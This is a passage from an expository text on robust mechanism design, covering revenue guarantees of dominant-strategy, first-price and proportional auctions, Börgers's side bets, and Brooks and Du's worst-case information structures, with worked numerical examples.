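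The two bidders' beliefs could come from a shared prior that gives probability 1/2 to both having value 2 and 1/6 to each of the other three pairs of values. This prior differs from the seller's distribution, so the seller and the two bidders together have no common prior.

### The condition for the general result

Suppose there are many possible values, spaced Δ apart. In the worst case, a bidder with value v believes about her rivals what the seller would believe if she knew only that this bidder's value was v or more. The bidder with the highest possible value therefore agrees with the seller, and bidders with lower values have distorted beliefs. As Chung and Ely show, expected revenue under these beliefs is at most the average virtual value of the winner. Bidder i's virtual value is

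vᵢ − Δ × Pr(bidder i has more than vᵢ, the others have v₋ᵢ) / Pr(bidder i has vᵢ, the others have v₋ᵢ).

The subtracted term is the revenue the seller gives up on bidders with higher values when she sells to this one. In the example, a bidder with value 2 has a virtual value of 2. A bidder with value 1 has a virtual value of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 against a rival with value 1, and 1 − 3 = −2 against a rival with value 2. The winner's average virtual value is 3/8 × 2/3 + 5/8 × 2 = 1.5.

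To reach this bound, the seller should give the good to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keep it if all virtual values are negative. A dominant-strategy auction can do this only if no bidder becomes less likely to win as her own value rises. Chung and Ely's regularity condition ensures this by requiring that if a bidder's virtual value is at least as high as a rival's, it is strictly higher than his at any higher value of hers, and that if it is at least zero, it is positive at any higher value of hers. Under this condition, the best dominant-strategy auction has the highest guarantee of all mechanisms.

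For two bidders with two values each, the condition holds if each bidder's low value is below the other's high value. In general, it is enough to make two familiar assumptions, that values are affiliated (a strong form of positive correlation) and that the probability of a value, divided by the probability of a higher value, rises with the value.

Chung and Ely conclude that if the distribution is also symmetric between bidders, an English auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, is optimal with a suitable reserve price. The example doesn't show this because its possible values are too far apart. A plain second-price auction earns only 1.375 there, because a bidder with value 2 pays 1 instead of 1.5 against a rival with value 1. This difference is small when the possible values are close together.

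### When beliefs help the seller after all

The result can fail without regularity. Chung and Ely give an example in which bidder 1's value is 5 or 10 and bidder 2's is 2 or 4.

| | Bidder 1 has 5 | Bidder 1 has 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 2 has 4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 has 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If bidder 2 values the item at 4, the seller is sure that bidder 1 values it at 5 and wants to sell it to him for 5. If bidder 2's value is 2, bidder 1's value is more likely to be 10, so the seller wants to offer him the item for 10 and sell it to bidder 2 for 2 if he refuses. But when bidder 1's value is 5, bidder 2 would then win with a value of 2 and lose with a value of 4, which no dominant-strategy auction allows. The best dominant-strategy auction always offers the item to bidder 1 for 10 and sells it to bidder 2 for 2 if bidder 1 refuses, which earns 6 on average.

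For any beliefs the seller attributes to the bidders, some mechanism earns more than 6. Suppose that bidder 2, with a value of 4, thinks there is a real chance that bidder 1 has 10. The seller is certain that bidder 1 does not, so she can offer bidder 2 the good in that event as well, in exchange for slightly more than 2 in the event that will actually occur. If bidder 2 thinks there is almost no such chance, the seller can use other bets to exploit the difference between her beliefs and those of a bidder with value 2. The better mechanism depends on the beliefs, so the example does not show whether a single mechanism could earn more than 6 for all of them.

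*Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (Chen and Li, 2018) extends the positive result beyond auctions of a single good. Its condition, the uniform shortest-path tree, requires each type to be tempted to imitate the same other type, whatever the other participants report and whatever outcome the designer wants. In an auction, for example, a bidder is tempted to claim the next lower value. Under a suitable version of regularity, this condition ensures that no mechanism has a higher guarantee than the best dominant-strategy mechanism. The condition holds for public goods, for trade between a known buyer and a known seller, and for some auctions of several units in which bidders have private limits on how many they want.

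The condition fails when traders do not know whether they will buy or sell, because a seller wants to overstate her value and a buyer wants to understate hers. Li gives an example with a broker and two traders who each own half a unit of a good. Trader 1 values a whole unit at 18 or 38, and trader 2 values it at 10 or 30. Both values are low with probability 3/8, both are high with probability 3/8, and each mixed pair has probability 1/8. The best dominant-strategy mechanism earns the broker 3 on average.

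The broker loses 6 under that mechanism when the values are 38 and 10. Trader 1 buys trader 2's half for 9, but the broker has to pay 15 to trader 2 for it, because she could get 15 by claiming a value of 30. If trader 1's value were 18, however, the same claim would force her to pay 15 for a half unit worth 5 to her. The broker can therefore let her either sell her half for 5, whatever trader 1's value is, or take the terms meant for a trader with value 30. She takes those terms only if she thinks trader 1's value is more likely to be 38 than 18. Whichever she chooses, the broker earns at least 4 for every pair of values. Here a single mechanism has a higher guarantee than every dominant-strategy mechanism.

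Yamashita and Zhu (2022), in *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms*, find that Chung and Ely's conclusion extends to ex post equilibrium when bidders' values depend on one another's information, provided this dependence is weak enough. In the 2018 version, they require regularity and that the others' information never changes the ranking of a bidder's types. In the oil-tract auction, for example, a bidder with a higher estimate always has a higher value, whatever her rivals' estimates are.

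If the ranking can reverse, the seller can often do better. In one of their examples, the seller has a copy of the good for each of two bidders, and bidder 1 is either type A or type B. Bidder 2's information determines which of two states holds. In the first state, A values the good at 2 and B values it at 1, and the best ex post mechanism sells to both types for 1. In the second, the values are swapped, and the mechanism sells only to B, for 2. Type A gains 1 in the first state because she could claim to be B and buy for 1. But the same claim would make her pay 2 in the second state for something worth 1 to her. So unless she is certain of the state, the seller can charge her a little more in both states, about 0.29 more if she thinks they are equally likely.

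The seller earns more this way for every belief that leaves type A uncertain, but the gain shrinks towards zero as her beliefs approach certainty and turn out to be right. The revenue guaranteed across all these beliefs therefore stays the same.

### Börgers's side bets

Tilman Börgers raised a different objection in *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2017), a comment on Chung and Ely's paper. He accepts that a dominant-strategy auction can have the highest revenue guarantee, but argues that this is not a strong enough reason to choose it. For every such auction, he constructs another mechanism that lets the bidders bet with one another and charges them a small fee. This mechanism never earns less than the original auction and sometimes earns more.

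Suppose a third bidder joins the auction above. Bidder 1 thinks the newcomer has value 2 with probability 3/4, and bidder 2 thinks the probability is 1/4. The seller offers them a bet in which bidder 2 pays bidder 1 an amount of 1 if the newcomer reports 2, and bidder 1 pays bidder 2 the same amount otherwise. Each also pays the seller a fee of 0.1. Each expects to gain 3/4 − 1/4 − 0.1 = 0.4, so both accept, and the seller earns an extra 0.2 whatever the newcomer reports. The newcomer has no stake in the bet, so it gives her no reason to change her report. If bidder 1 or bidder 2 declines, the original auction goes ahead.

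The bets do not raise the guarantee, because under some beliefs nobody accepts them. In the two-bidder example, no mechanism earns more than 1.5 under the worst beliefs, with or without bets. The original auction and the one with bets therefore tie under the worst-case criterion, although the one with bets weakly dominates the original. Börgers, Li and Wang (2024), in *Undominated Mechanisms*, propose that designers also rule out dominated mechanisms.

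According to Li, Börgers pointed out two limits to his argument. First, the seller cannot collect a fee if the bidders can arrange the bets without her. Second, the bets disappear if the seller considers only beliefs that rule out speculative trade, as beliefs from a common prior do. If two people start from the same prior, each treats the other's willingness to bet as a reason not to, and they cannot both expect to gain after paying a fee.

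However, restricting beliefs in this way can undermine Chung and Ely's theorem if the common prior has to agree with the seller's distribution. They say the proof can be adapted to some distributions, especially those close to independence, but they also give a regular example in which it cannot. Bidder 1's value is 4 or 9, bidder 2's is 5 or 11, and the best dominant-strategy auction earns 7.1. For every common prior that agrees with the seller's distribution, some mechanism earns more. Chung and Ely respond that the common prior is itself a strong assumption about common knowledge, and that someone who follows Wilson's programme should not insist on it. Anyone who defends the theorem this way has to allow the disagreements that make Börgers's bets profitable.

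A weaker assumption is that the bidders share a prior with each other, which may differ from the seller's. In the example with values 1 and 2, this assumption rules out bets between the bidders but allows the worst beliefs, so the limit of 1.5 still holds.

Brooks and Du reply that a mechanism built to adapt to every pattern of beliefs would be too complex for real bidders to play. This is a good reason not to look for the best possible set of bets, but a weaker one against adding a single optional bet with a fixed fee. Li replies that having the highest guarantee is only a minimum requirement for a mechanism. On this view, Börgers's objection shows that meeting the requirement is not enough to recommend a dominant-strategy mechanism. The broker example is more damaging, because there the best dominant-strategy mechanism does not even meet the requirement.

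## Guarantees over every information structure and every equilibrium

Chung and Ely's seller knows nothing about her bidders' beliefs, but she assumes that each bidder knows his own value and that the bidders will play the equilibrium she prefers. *On the Structure of Informationally Robust Optimal Mechanisms* (Brooks and Du, 2024) drops both assumptions. Brooks and Du's designer knows only the probability of each state of the fundamentals. The players may know everything about the state or nothing, not even their own values, and the designer expects them to play the equilibrium that is worst for her. Brooks and Du keep the common prior, which Chung and Ely gave up.

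Ex post equilibrium is of little use to this designer. Players who may know nothing have no payoff types to report, so she could implement ex post only outcomes that ignore private information. She therefore has to use mechanisms in which players act on their beliefs.

### Guarantee and potential

Let W(M, I, b) be the designer's expected payoff when the mechanism is M, the information structure is I and the players play the equilibrium b. The guarantee of a mechanism is its lowest payoff over all information structures and equilibria:

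G(M) = min over I and b of W(M, I, b).

The potential of an information structure is the highest payoff that a designer who knew it could get, if she could also choose the equilibrium:

P(I) = max over M and b of W(M, I, b).

For example, suppose a seller has one good, which costs her nothing, and faces one buyer. The good is worth 1 or 0 to him with equal probability. If he doesn't know which, she can charge 0.5 and always sell. If he knows the value, she can charge 1 and sell half the time. Both information structures therefore have a potential of 0.5.

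Partial information can be much worse for her. Suppose the buyer's signal leaves him with an estimate v of the good's value, and the probability that v is at least p is 0.187/p for every p between 0.187 and 1. These estimates average 0.5, which is the good's expected value. Every price in this range gives her an expected revenue of 0.187, and Myerson's theory implies that no other way of selling to a single buyer earns more. The potential is therefore only 0.187.

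No guarantee can exceed any potential. Take any mechanism M in which the players are always willing to take part, and any information structure I. If both are finite, the game they define has at least one equilibrium b. Then

G(M) ≤ W(M, I, b) ≤ P(I),

because G(M) is a minimum over a set of cases that includes this one, and P(I) is a maximum over such a set. If a designer finds a mechanism and an information structure for which G(M) = P(I), she knows that no mechanism has a higher guarantee and no information structure has a lower potential.

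The seller in the example can find such a pair. She draws a price p at random between 0.187 and 1, with density 1/(1.678p), and the buyer accepts any price up to his estimate v. If v is at least 0.187, he pays (v − 0.187)/1.678 on average. If v is lower, he pays nothing, which is more than (v − 0.187)/1.678 because that is negative. His estimate averages 0.5 whatever he has learned, so the seller earns at least (0.5 − 0.187)/1.678 = 0.187 on average. Her guarantee equals the potential above, so both are optimal. This is the one-bidder case of an auction that Brooks and Du solve in their survey.

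The minimax theorem does not show that such a pair always exists, because the guarantee uses the worst equilibrium, the potential uses the best, and the set of equilibria can change abruptly with the mechanism and the information.

### Finding the worst case

A mechanism's guarantee is the designer's lowest payoff over all its Bayes correlated equilibria, which a linear program can find.

Suppose the seller charges 1/4. In the worst case, a mediator advises the buyer to stay out whenever the good is worth 0, which has probability 1/2, and in a third of the cases in which it is worth 1, which adds 1/6. On hearing this advice, the buyer expects the good to be worth (1/6)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 1/4, which equals the price, so he is willing to obey. He buys with probability 1/3, so this price guarantees revenue of 1/12, or about 0.083.

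The linear program also gives a multiplier for each way of disobeying each recommendation, which measures how much that deviation limits the worst case. Here the multiplier is 1/3 for buying when told to stay out and zero for staying out when told to buy.

After rescaling, the multipliers for each recommendation are probabilities over actions. Brooks and Du (2024), in *Dual Reductions and the First-Order Approach for Informationally Robust Mechanism Design*, call this mixed strategy the most tempting deviation. The linear program would have the same optimal value if it required only that players not want to switch to this mixed strategy.

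### Putting the actions in order

Brooks and Du use the most tempting deviations to build a new mechanism, called a dual reduction, whose actions are numbered from 0. Action 0 is a safe action from the original mechanism, such as staying out. Action 1 is the most tempting deviation from action 0. To play action 2, a player draws an original action according to action 1 and then makes the most tempting deviation from the action she drew. Each later action adds another deviation in the same way.

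In the example with a price of 1/4, the rescaling turns the multiplier of 1/3 into a probability of 1/4 of switching from staying out to buying. Action 1 therefore leads to a purchase with probability 1/4, action 2 with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16, and action 3 with probability 37/64. The probability approaches 1 for higher actions.

The new mechanism's guarantee is at least as high as the old one's, because players can now choose only certain mixtures of the old actions, so fewer outcomes are possible, and they can still make the deviation that limited the worst case by moving up one step. In the example, the guarantee stays at 1/12. The list of actions is infinite, but later actions differ less and less, so the designer can cut the list off while lowering the guarantee by as little as she likes.

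Finite mechanisms matter here because a guarantee over all equilibria is of little use if the game may have no equilibrium. Some older mechanisms remove bad equilibria by having players who disagree compete to name the highest number. No player has a best reply in this contest, which a finite mechanism cannot include.

A designer who wants a guarantee close to the highest possible can therefore consider only mechanisms with ordered actions and check only whether each player would gain by moving up one step. In classical auction theory, economists need strong assumptions about bidders' information before they can ignore all but the neighbouring types, but here the same kind of structure follows from the search for the best guarantee.

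### The strategic virtual objective

Write a for the combination of actions, and let w(a, θ) and uᵢ(a, θ) be the expected payoffs of the designer and of player i in state θ. The strategic virtual objective is

λ(a, θ) = w(a, θ) + C Σᵢ [uᵢ(aᵢ + 1, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(a, θ)].

It is the designer's payoff plus C, a positive constant that the designer chooses, times the sum of what each player would gain by moving up one step while the others stay where they are. A player already at the top has a gain of zero.

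In equilibrium, nobody gains on average by moving up, so the second term averages zero or less. The designer's expected payoff is therefore at least the average of λ. At worst, information leads the players to the actions with the lowest λ in each state, so

G(M) ≥ Σ μ(θ) × [min over a of λ(a, θ)],

where μ(θ) is the probability of state θ and the sum is over states. In other words, the guarantee is at least the average, over states, of the lowest strategic virtual objective.

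Suppose the seller offers the buyer a half chance of getting the good for 1/8, or the good for certain for 3/8. With C = 1, the strategic virtual objective is:

| Buyer's action | Chance of getting the good | Payment | λ if the good is worth 1 | λ if it is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | −1/8 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 | −1/8 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

For instance, a buyer who takes nothing when the good is worth 1 would gain 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8 by switching to action 1. The average of the lowest values is ½ × 3/8 − ½ × 1/8 = 1/8, so the seller is guaranteed at least 1/8, compared with 1/12 from charging 1/4. The bound is exact because a buyer who learns nothing about the good's value is indifferent between the two offers and may choose the half chance, which earns the seller 1/8.

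The seller sets her terms so that λ is the same for every action when the good is worth 1. If λ were lower for one action, some information structure could lead the buyer towards that action, and the seller could raise her guarantee by evening out the values of λ.

If she has the probabilities wrong and the good is worth 1 with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, these offers still guarantee 0.4 × 3/8 − 0.6 × 1/8 = 0.075. Brooks and Du show that, in general, an error in μ lowers the bound by no more than this kind of calculation gives.

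### Closing in from both sides

For a given C and number of actions, the designer can choose the outcomes to maximise this bound. This is also a linear program, because λ(a, θ) is linear in the outcome probabilities. She maximises Σ μ(θ)λ(θ) subject to two constraints: λ(θ) ≤ λ(a, θ) for every a and θ, and action 0 must keep each player safe.

A similar program bounds the lowest potential from above. It numbers the signals instead of the actions, and requires only that nobody wants to imitate the next lower signal and that players with the lowest signal are willing to take part. Over all information structures, the program minimises the expected highest value of the informational virtual objective, which is the designer's payoff minus what she must leave to players who could imitate a lower signal. This objective generalises Myerson's virtual value.

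Dual reduction also works for information. The multipliers now describe how tempted each type of a player is to imitate another type or to leave. Brooks and Du imagine a player following these temptations step by step, and they tell her only how many steps she would take before leaving, or that she would never leave. She then has less information for the designer to elicit, so the potential cannot rise.

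In 2024, Brooks and Du first proved only that these programs give valid bounds. With dual reductions they then proved that, as the number of steps grows, one program converges to the highest guarantee and the other to the lowest potential. In the one-buyer example, the two sides approach each other like this:

| Offers to the buyer | Highest guarantee | Signals | Lowest potential |
|---|---|---|---|
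| 1 | 0.086 | 2 | 0.293 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 3 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 4 | 0.232 |
| 10 | 0.172 | 11 | 0.202 |
| 100 | 0.185 | 101 | 0.188 |
| No limit | 0.187 | No limit | 0.187 |

With three signals, for example, the lowest potential comes from estimates of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 then all earn 1/4.

The two programs are almost duals of each other, except that one uses steps up and the other steps down, and they treat participation differently. If the best mechanism becomes smooth as the number of actions grows, small steps up and down have nearly the same effect, so the first difference disappears. The two limits can still differ because of participation.

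### Safe participation

An action is secure if it leaves a player at least as well off as staying out, whatever the others do and whatever the state. A mechanism is participation secure if every player has such an action. First-price and second-price auctions qualify because a bidder can always bid zero. Brooks and Du require participation security of every mechanism when they compute guarantees. For potentials, they require only that each player, given her signal, expects to be no worse off in the equilibrium the designer chooses than if she stayed out.

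These constraints make the problem hard. Brooks and Du point out in the survey that if a government can force people to take part, the worst case is trivial: people know nothing, and the government can do no better than pick the outcome that is best on average.

In the same survey, Brooks and Du worried that participation security was too strong a requirement. A designer might accept a mechanism in which players have no secure action, as long as they never expect to lose in any equilibrium under any information structure. Their 2026 working paper, *Participation Security and Elementary Mechanisms*, shows that for every such mechanism, some participation-secure mechanism has a guarantee at least as high.

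Brooks sketched the proof in his 2026 lecture. It uses another kind of dual reduction, adapted from a 1997 paper by Myerson, in which the multipliers describe how a player might drift from one action to another. When the drift stays within a group of actions and keeps circulating among them, the new mechanism replaces the group with a single action that mixes them in their long-run proportions. For example, if a player drifts from one action to a second with probability 1/3 and back with probability 1/4, the merged action plays them with probabilities 3/7 and 4/7.

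Every equilibrium of the merged mechanism is also an equilibrium of the original, with players choosing the mixtures voluntarily. Merging therefore never adds a bad outcome, and taking part stays safe. The designer keeps merging until she reaches a mechanism with a Bayes correlated equilibrium in which every player strictly prefers to obey every recommendation. Because these preferences are strict, for any belief about the state and the others' actions, some information structure gives a player that belief with a tiny probability and leaves everyone else willing to obey. Taking part is safe under all these information structures, so the player has a reply to each belief that leaves her no worse off than staying out. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, she then has a single strategy, possibly mixed, that does this for every state and all actions of the others, which makes it a secure action.

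### A public good that everyone wants and nobody funds

The result does not apply when the designer can choose the equilibrium. Brooks and Du show how much this matters with an example in which two people can fund a public good that costs 1. The good is worth the same to both, either zero or some number between 1/2 and 1. Suppose it is worth 0.8 with probability 0.9 and zero otherwise. The designer wants to maximize total surplus, and the contributions must cover the cost exactly.

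Since the good may be worthless, a funder must pay nothing when she plays her secure action. If one funder plays it, the other would have to pay the full cost of 1 for something worth at most 0.8 to her, so her best response is to play her secure action too. Every participation-secure mechanism therefore has an equilibrium in which nobody pays and the good is not built, whatever the funders know, so the highest guarantee is zero.

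The lowest potential is much higher, at 0.44. Given any information structure, the designer can ask both funders for their signals, build the good if its expected value to each is at least 1/2, and split the cost equally. The funders then have identical interests, so honesty is an equilibrium, and neither expects to lose. If they know nothing, the expected value is 0.72 to each and the surplus is 2 × 0.72 − 1 = 0.44. Information can only raise this surplus, because it lets them avoid building a worthless good, so no information structure has a lower potential. The gap between the lowest potential and the highest guarantee, called the duality gap, is also 0.44.

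The gap arises because the designer cannot stop the funders from playing the bad equilibrium. She could avoid it by always building the good and charging each funder 1/2, but a funder who learned that the good was worthless would refuse to take part.

A guarantee can be low even when the best equilibrium is played. Suppose instead that the good is worth 1.5 to one of the two funders and nothing to the other, and that each is equally likely to be the one who values it. Brooks and Du show that under some information structures even the best equilibrium of the best mechanism yields almost nothing. The highest guarantee and the lowest potential are then both zero, although everyone knows that the good is worth building.

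Brooks and Du have proved that there is no gap in a large class of problems where a seller wants to maximize revenue from any number of goods. Bidders' values may depend on one another's information, but a bidder's value for several goods must be the sum of her values for each. The proof also assumes that payments have no upper limit, that every combination of values on the designer's list has positive probability, and that any bidder might value all the goods at zero. It shows that the bounds will meet if a designer computes them with enough actions and signals, but it does not produce the best auction. Brooks and Du have also found matching pairs for particular auctions, trades and public goods.

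They have no general test for a gap, but they suspect that a gap may appear when the information structure with the lowest potential leaves every player strictly willing to take part. The public good worth 0.8 meets this condition, since uninformed funders each expect to gain 0.22.

### The authors' doubts

In their survey, Brooks and Du defend the approach as a way to find simple mechanisms that work well in many environments, and then question both claims. Ordered actions make a mechanism easier to analyse, but what matters in practice is whether players can reach an equilibrium. They admit they have no definition of simplicity. In the lecture, Brooks adds that the actions are not an intuitive language for people. A buyer can easily choose between the two offers above, but a player in a larger mechanism may have to pick a number from 0 to 100 whose effect on her depends on the numbers others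 pick.

They think the more serious problem is their failure to explain when equilibrium stops being a convincing prediction. The guarantee covers every equilibrium, but it doesn't apply if people don't reach one. The survey's partial defence is that the guarantee requires only that players not pass up gains from moving one step up, so it should hold even for people who notice only small improvements on what they are doing. This is a weaker requirement than full optimisation, and players might meet it through trial and error in a mechanism they use often. The defence is less reassuring for a one-shot game, where a player has to judge the value of a step up from her beliefs about what the others will do, with no chance to correct a mistake.

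Their other main doubt is that the worst case may be the wrong one to plan for. A mechanism that always earns 1 has a higher guarantee than one that earns 2 except in a single implausible case, where it earns nothing. Similarly, in the one-buyer example, if the buyer knows the good's exact value, the seller's two offers earn 3/16 on average, while a price of 1 earns 1/2. Brooks and Du recommend looking at the information structure that a mechanism guards against and, if it seems implausible, excluding it and solving the problem again. They have begun to work out how to do this when the designer knows that the players have at least, or at most, some particular information. So far, though, the approach has not provided a reason for a designer to assume that bidders know their own values, as Myerson, Chung and Ely all did.

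## What auctions and trading rules can guarantee, in numbers

Bidders for an oil tract do not know exactly how much oil it holds, and the seller rarely knows which of them has the better survey. In *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017) found the seller's lowest possible revenue from a first-price auction across all information structures and equilibria. To calculate this minimum, the seller needs to know only the distribution of values.

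### The lowest revenue from a first-price auction

Suppose a good has the same value to two bidders, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The good always sells, so the seller and the bidders share 1/2 on average. If the bidders have the same information, they bid the price up to the good's expected value, and the seller earns the full 1/2 on average. If one bidder knows the value and the other knows nothing, the informed bidder bids half the value, the other bids a random amount between 0 and 1/2, and the seller earns 1/3 on average.

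Revenue can fall further, but only so far, because a bidder gains by bidding more when winning bids are too low. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, in a 2018 letter also titled *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, turn this into a number. Suppose a bidder raises all her bids below some level to that level and leaves the rest alone. Let β(v) be the winning bid when the value is v, and suppose that it rises with v and that each bidder wins half the time. If she raises her low bids to β(w), she wins at every value below w. She gains nothing from this only if

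∫₀ʷ (v − β(w)) dv ≤ ½ ∫₀ʷ (v − β(v)) dv,

which simplifies to

β(w) ≥ w/4 + (1/2w) ∫₀ʷ β(v) dv.

Bids cannot be negative, so the winning bid is at least w/4. Substituting w/4 into the integral raises the bound to 5w/16. Repeating the step gives 21w/64, and the bound approaches w/3 with further repetition. Revenue is therefore at least a third of the average value, or 1/6. Bergemann and colleagues show that no other pattern of bids gives lower revenue.

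The seller earns exactly 1/6 when the bidders have the following information. One bidder, picked at random, sees the true value v. The other sees a random number that is below x with probability √(x/v), for any x up to v. Neither knows which of them saw the value, and each bids a third of the number she saw. A bidder knows that the good is worth at least her number, but if she wins, it is worth exactly her number, because the other bidder saw something lower. She therefore bids cautiously. If she bid more, she would win more often, but the gain from the extra wins would only just offset the higher price.

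When the bidders' values differ, the average value of the losing bidders replaces the common value, because the losers are the ones who might bid more. For two bidders with independent values uniform between 0 and 1, the lowest revenue is 5/3 − π/2, or about 0.096, whereas the seller would earn 1/3 if each bidder knew only her own value.

### Which of the familiar auctions guarantees most

*Revenue Guarantee Equivalence* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2019) compares the first-price auction with other auctions in which the highest bidder wins. These include the second-price auction, the all-pay auction (everyone pays her own bid) and a sealed-bid war of attrition (everyone pays the lower of her own bid and the second-highest bid). The paper proves that none of these has a higher guarantee than the first-price auction, and extends the result to the English auction.

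The proof evaluates the other auctions under the information that is worst for the first-price auction. Suppose a good has the same value to both bidders, either 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the worst case for the first-price auction, each bidder independently gets good news with probability 0.293, and the good is worth 1 if at least one of them does. A bidder without good news bids 0, and one with good news bids a random amount between 0 and 0.293. The seller earns 0.086 on average, out of an average surplus of 0.5.

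In a second-price auction with the same information, bidding 1 after good news and 0 otherwise is an equilibrium. The price is then 1 only if both bidders have good news, which happens with probability 0.293² = 0.086, so the seller earns the same. Each of the other auctions also has an equilibrium in which bidders treat their signals as if they were their own private values. By standard auction theory, these auctions earn no more than the first-price auction in such an equilibrium, so none of them can guarantee more.

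A guarantee can be much lower, however. If one bidder knows the common value and the other knows nothing, the informed bidder can bid the value in a second-price auction and the other can bid 0, leaving the seller with nothing. The usual assumption that nobody plays a weakly dominated strategy (one that another strategy matches in every case and beats in some) does not rule out this equilibrium. The uninformed bidder breaks even whatever he bids against the informed bidder's bid, and his bid of 0 is not dominated.

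The first-price, second-price and English auctions guarantee the same revenue if the seller also assumes that the information treats the bidders symmetrically, that their signals are affiliated, and that they play the equilibrium in which a higher signal leads to a higher bid. Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber showed in 1982 that, under these conditions, the second-price auction earns at least as much as the first-price auction, and the English auction at least as much as the second-price. With a common value, all three earn the same in the first-price auction's worst case, so their guarantees are equal.

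The ranking reverses if bidders know their own values and avoid dominated bids. Each bidder then bids her value in a second-price auction, so the price is the second-highest value whatever the bidders know about each other. In a first-price auction, bidders who know all the values bid the price up to the same level, but with other information they may pay less. A seller therefore has to judge how well bidders know their own values before she can use either ranking.

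### The proportional auction

The first-price auction guarantees the seller 0.086. The seller could guarantee more than twice as much, 0.187 for a good worth 0 or 1, by ignoring one of the bidders and offering the other the random price described earlier. Adding a reserve price can raise the first-price guarantee to at most about 0.11 in this example.

Du (2016), in *Robust Mechanisms Under Common Valuation*, designed an auction for common values with a much higher guarantee. Each bidder asks for some fraction z of the good and pays X(e^(z/A) − 1) regardless of how much she receives, where the seller sets the constants X and A in advance. All bidders split an amount equal to the lowest request equally. Those who asked for more then equally split the difference between the lowest request and the next lowest, and so on up to the highest request. With two bidders and a good worth 0 or 1, Du's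 auction guarantees at least 0.24.

Brooks and Du (2021), in *Optimal Auction Design With Common Values*, found the auction with the highest guarantee, which they call the proportional auction. Each bidder i submits a number xᵢ of zero or more, which is not an amount of money. If S is the sum of these numbers, bidder i gets the good with probability

qᵢ = xᵢ / max(S, c),

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution of the value and the number of bidders. Here c is 2.674. Bidder i also pays the fraction xᵢ/S of a total payment T(S), which in this example is

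T(S) = 0.1206 (eˢ − 1 − S)/S if S is at most 2.674, and T(S) = 0.627 − 0.373/S if S is higher.

Both bidders therefore pay the same price per unit of probability, and that price rises with the sum of their numbers.

| Sum of the two numbers | Probability that the good sells | Price per unit of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 2.67 | 1 | 0.49 |
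| 4 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Very large | 1 | 0.63 |

A bidder who submits 0 pays nothing, so bidders can take part without risking a loss. The guarantee follows from the strategic virtual objective, which is revenue plus what the bidders would gain by raising their numbers slightly. With these payments, the objective equals 0.627 for every pair of numbers if the good is worth 1, and is at least −0.121 if the good is worth 0. The average of these two values is 0.253, so the seller earns at least that much in every equilibrium.

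### Why the worst signals are exponential

No auction can guarantee more than 0.253 in this example, because there is an information structure under which no auction earns more than that. Brooks and Du's survey derives this information structure from the condition that the seller has no profitable side bets.

Suppose each bidder's signal is 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each bidder is tempted only to claim the next lower signal. If the seller charges bidder 1 slightly more at one particular pair of signals, she collects the extra money whenever that pair occurs. The charge also makes bidder 1 more tempted to understate that signal, which costs the seller money, and less tempted to claim it when the true signal is one step higher, which earns her money. If the net effect were positive, the seller could profit without limit by raising the charge, and if it were negative, she could profit by lowering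 it.

The worst information structure must therefore make these effects cancel at every pair of signals. They cancel only if the probability of bidder 1's signal falls by the same factor with each step up, whatever bidder 2's signal is. The signals are therefore independent, and as the steps become small, the probability that a signal exceeds x approaches e^(−x).

The good's expected value should also rise with the signals in a way that makes selling as unprofitable as possible. When signals are exponential, a bidder's virtual value is the good's expected value minus the rate at which that value rises with her signal. This difference is zero if the expected value grows in proportion to e^S, where S is now the sum of the signals. In the example, the expected value is e^(S − 2.674) until it reaches 1, where it has to stop. The seller therefore gains from a sale only when S is above 2.674, and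 the gain is then 1. The sum of two such signals exceeds 2.674 with probability 0.253, so the seller can earn at most 0.253.

The proportional auction's guarantee comes with lower revenue when the bidders' information is less unfavorable to the seller. If both bidders know nothing, she earns 0.5 from a first-price auction but only 0.253 from an equilibrium of the proportional auction. If both know the value, she again earns 0.5 from a first-price auction, but about 0.31 on average from the proportional auction with a high cap on the numbers bidders can submit. She needs the cap because bidders who know that the good is worth 1 keep trying to submit larger numbers than each other.

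### Adding bidders

The proportional auction's guarantee approaches the full surplus as the number of bidders grows. Brooks and Du prove this for any distribution of the common value, and it holds however the information changes as bidders join. Du had proved it earlier for his own auction. With a good worth 0 or 1, the guarantees are:

| Bidders | First-price auction | Proportional auction |
|---|---|---|
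| 1 | 0 | 0.187 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.253 |
| 5 | 0.128 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 0.141 | 0.378 |
| 100 | 0.152 | 0.460 |
| No limit | 0.153 | 0.500 |

The proportional auction's shortfall is about 0.4/√N with N bidders, so the seller needs four times as many bidders to halve it. In a first-price auction, the worst information always leaves bidders a large profit, because a bidder who wants to win more often has to pay more for everything she wins. In a large proportional auction, a bidder can buy a slightly larger share without raising the price much, so if the price were well below what bidders expected the good to be worth, many would want to buy more.

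### Trading when only the gain is certain

A designer may want to maximise how often two people trade, rather than a seller's revenue. Suppose the seller's cost of giving up a good is either 0 or h, with equal probability, and the buyer's value always exceeds this cost by g. Everyone knows that trade creates a gain of g, but possibly nobody knows what the good is worth. If h is at most g, any price between h and g suits both people whatever they know, so only the case where h is greater than g needs analysis.

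Let g = 100 and h = 150, so the seller's cost is 0 or 150 and the buyer's value is 100 or 250. No fixed price is safe. At 125, for example, a seller who knows her cost is 150 refuses to trade, and so does a buyer who knows his value is 100.

The mechanism with the highest guarantee again asks for two numbers, x₁ from the seller and x₂ from the buyer. The price is

100 + 50 × x₂/(x₁ + x₂),

and the probability of trade rises with the sum of the numbers. It is 0.56 when they add up to 0.5, 0.84 when they add up to 1, and 1 when they add up to about 2.26 or more. A trader who raises his or her number makes trade more likely but gets a worse price. Submitting 0 is safe, because the seller then always gets 150 and the buyer always pays 100.

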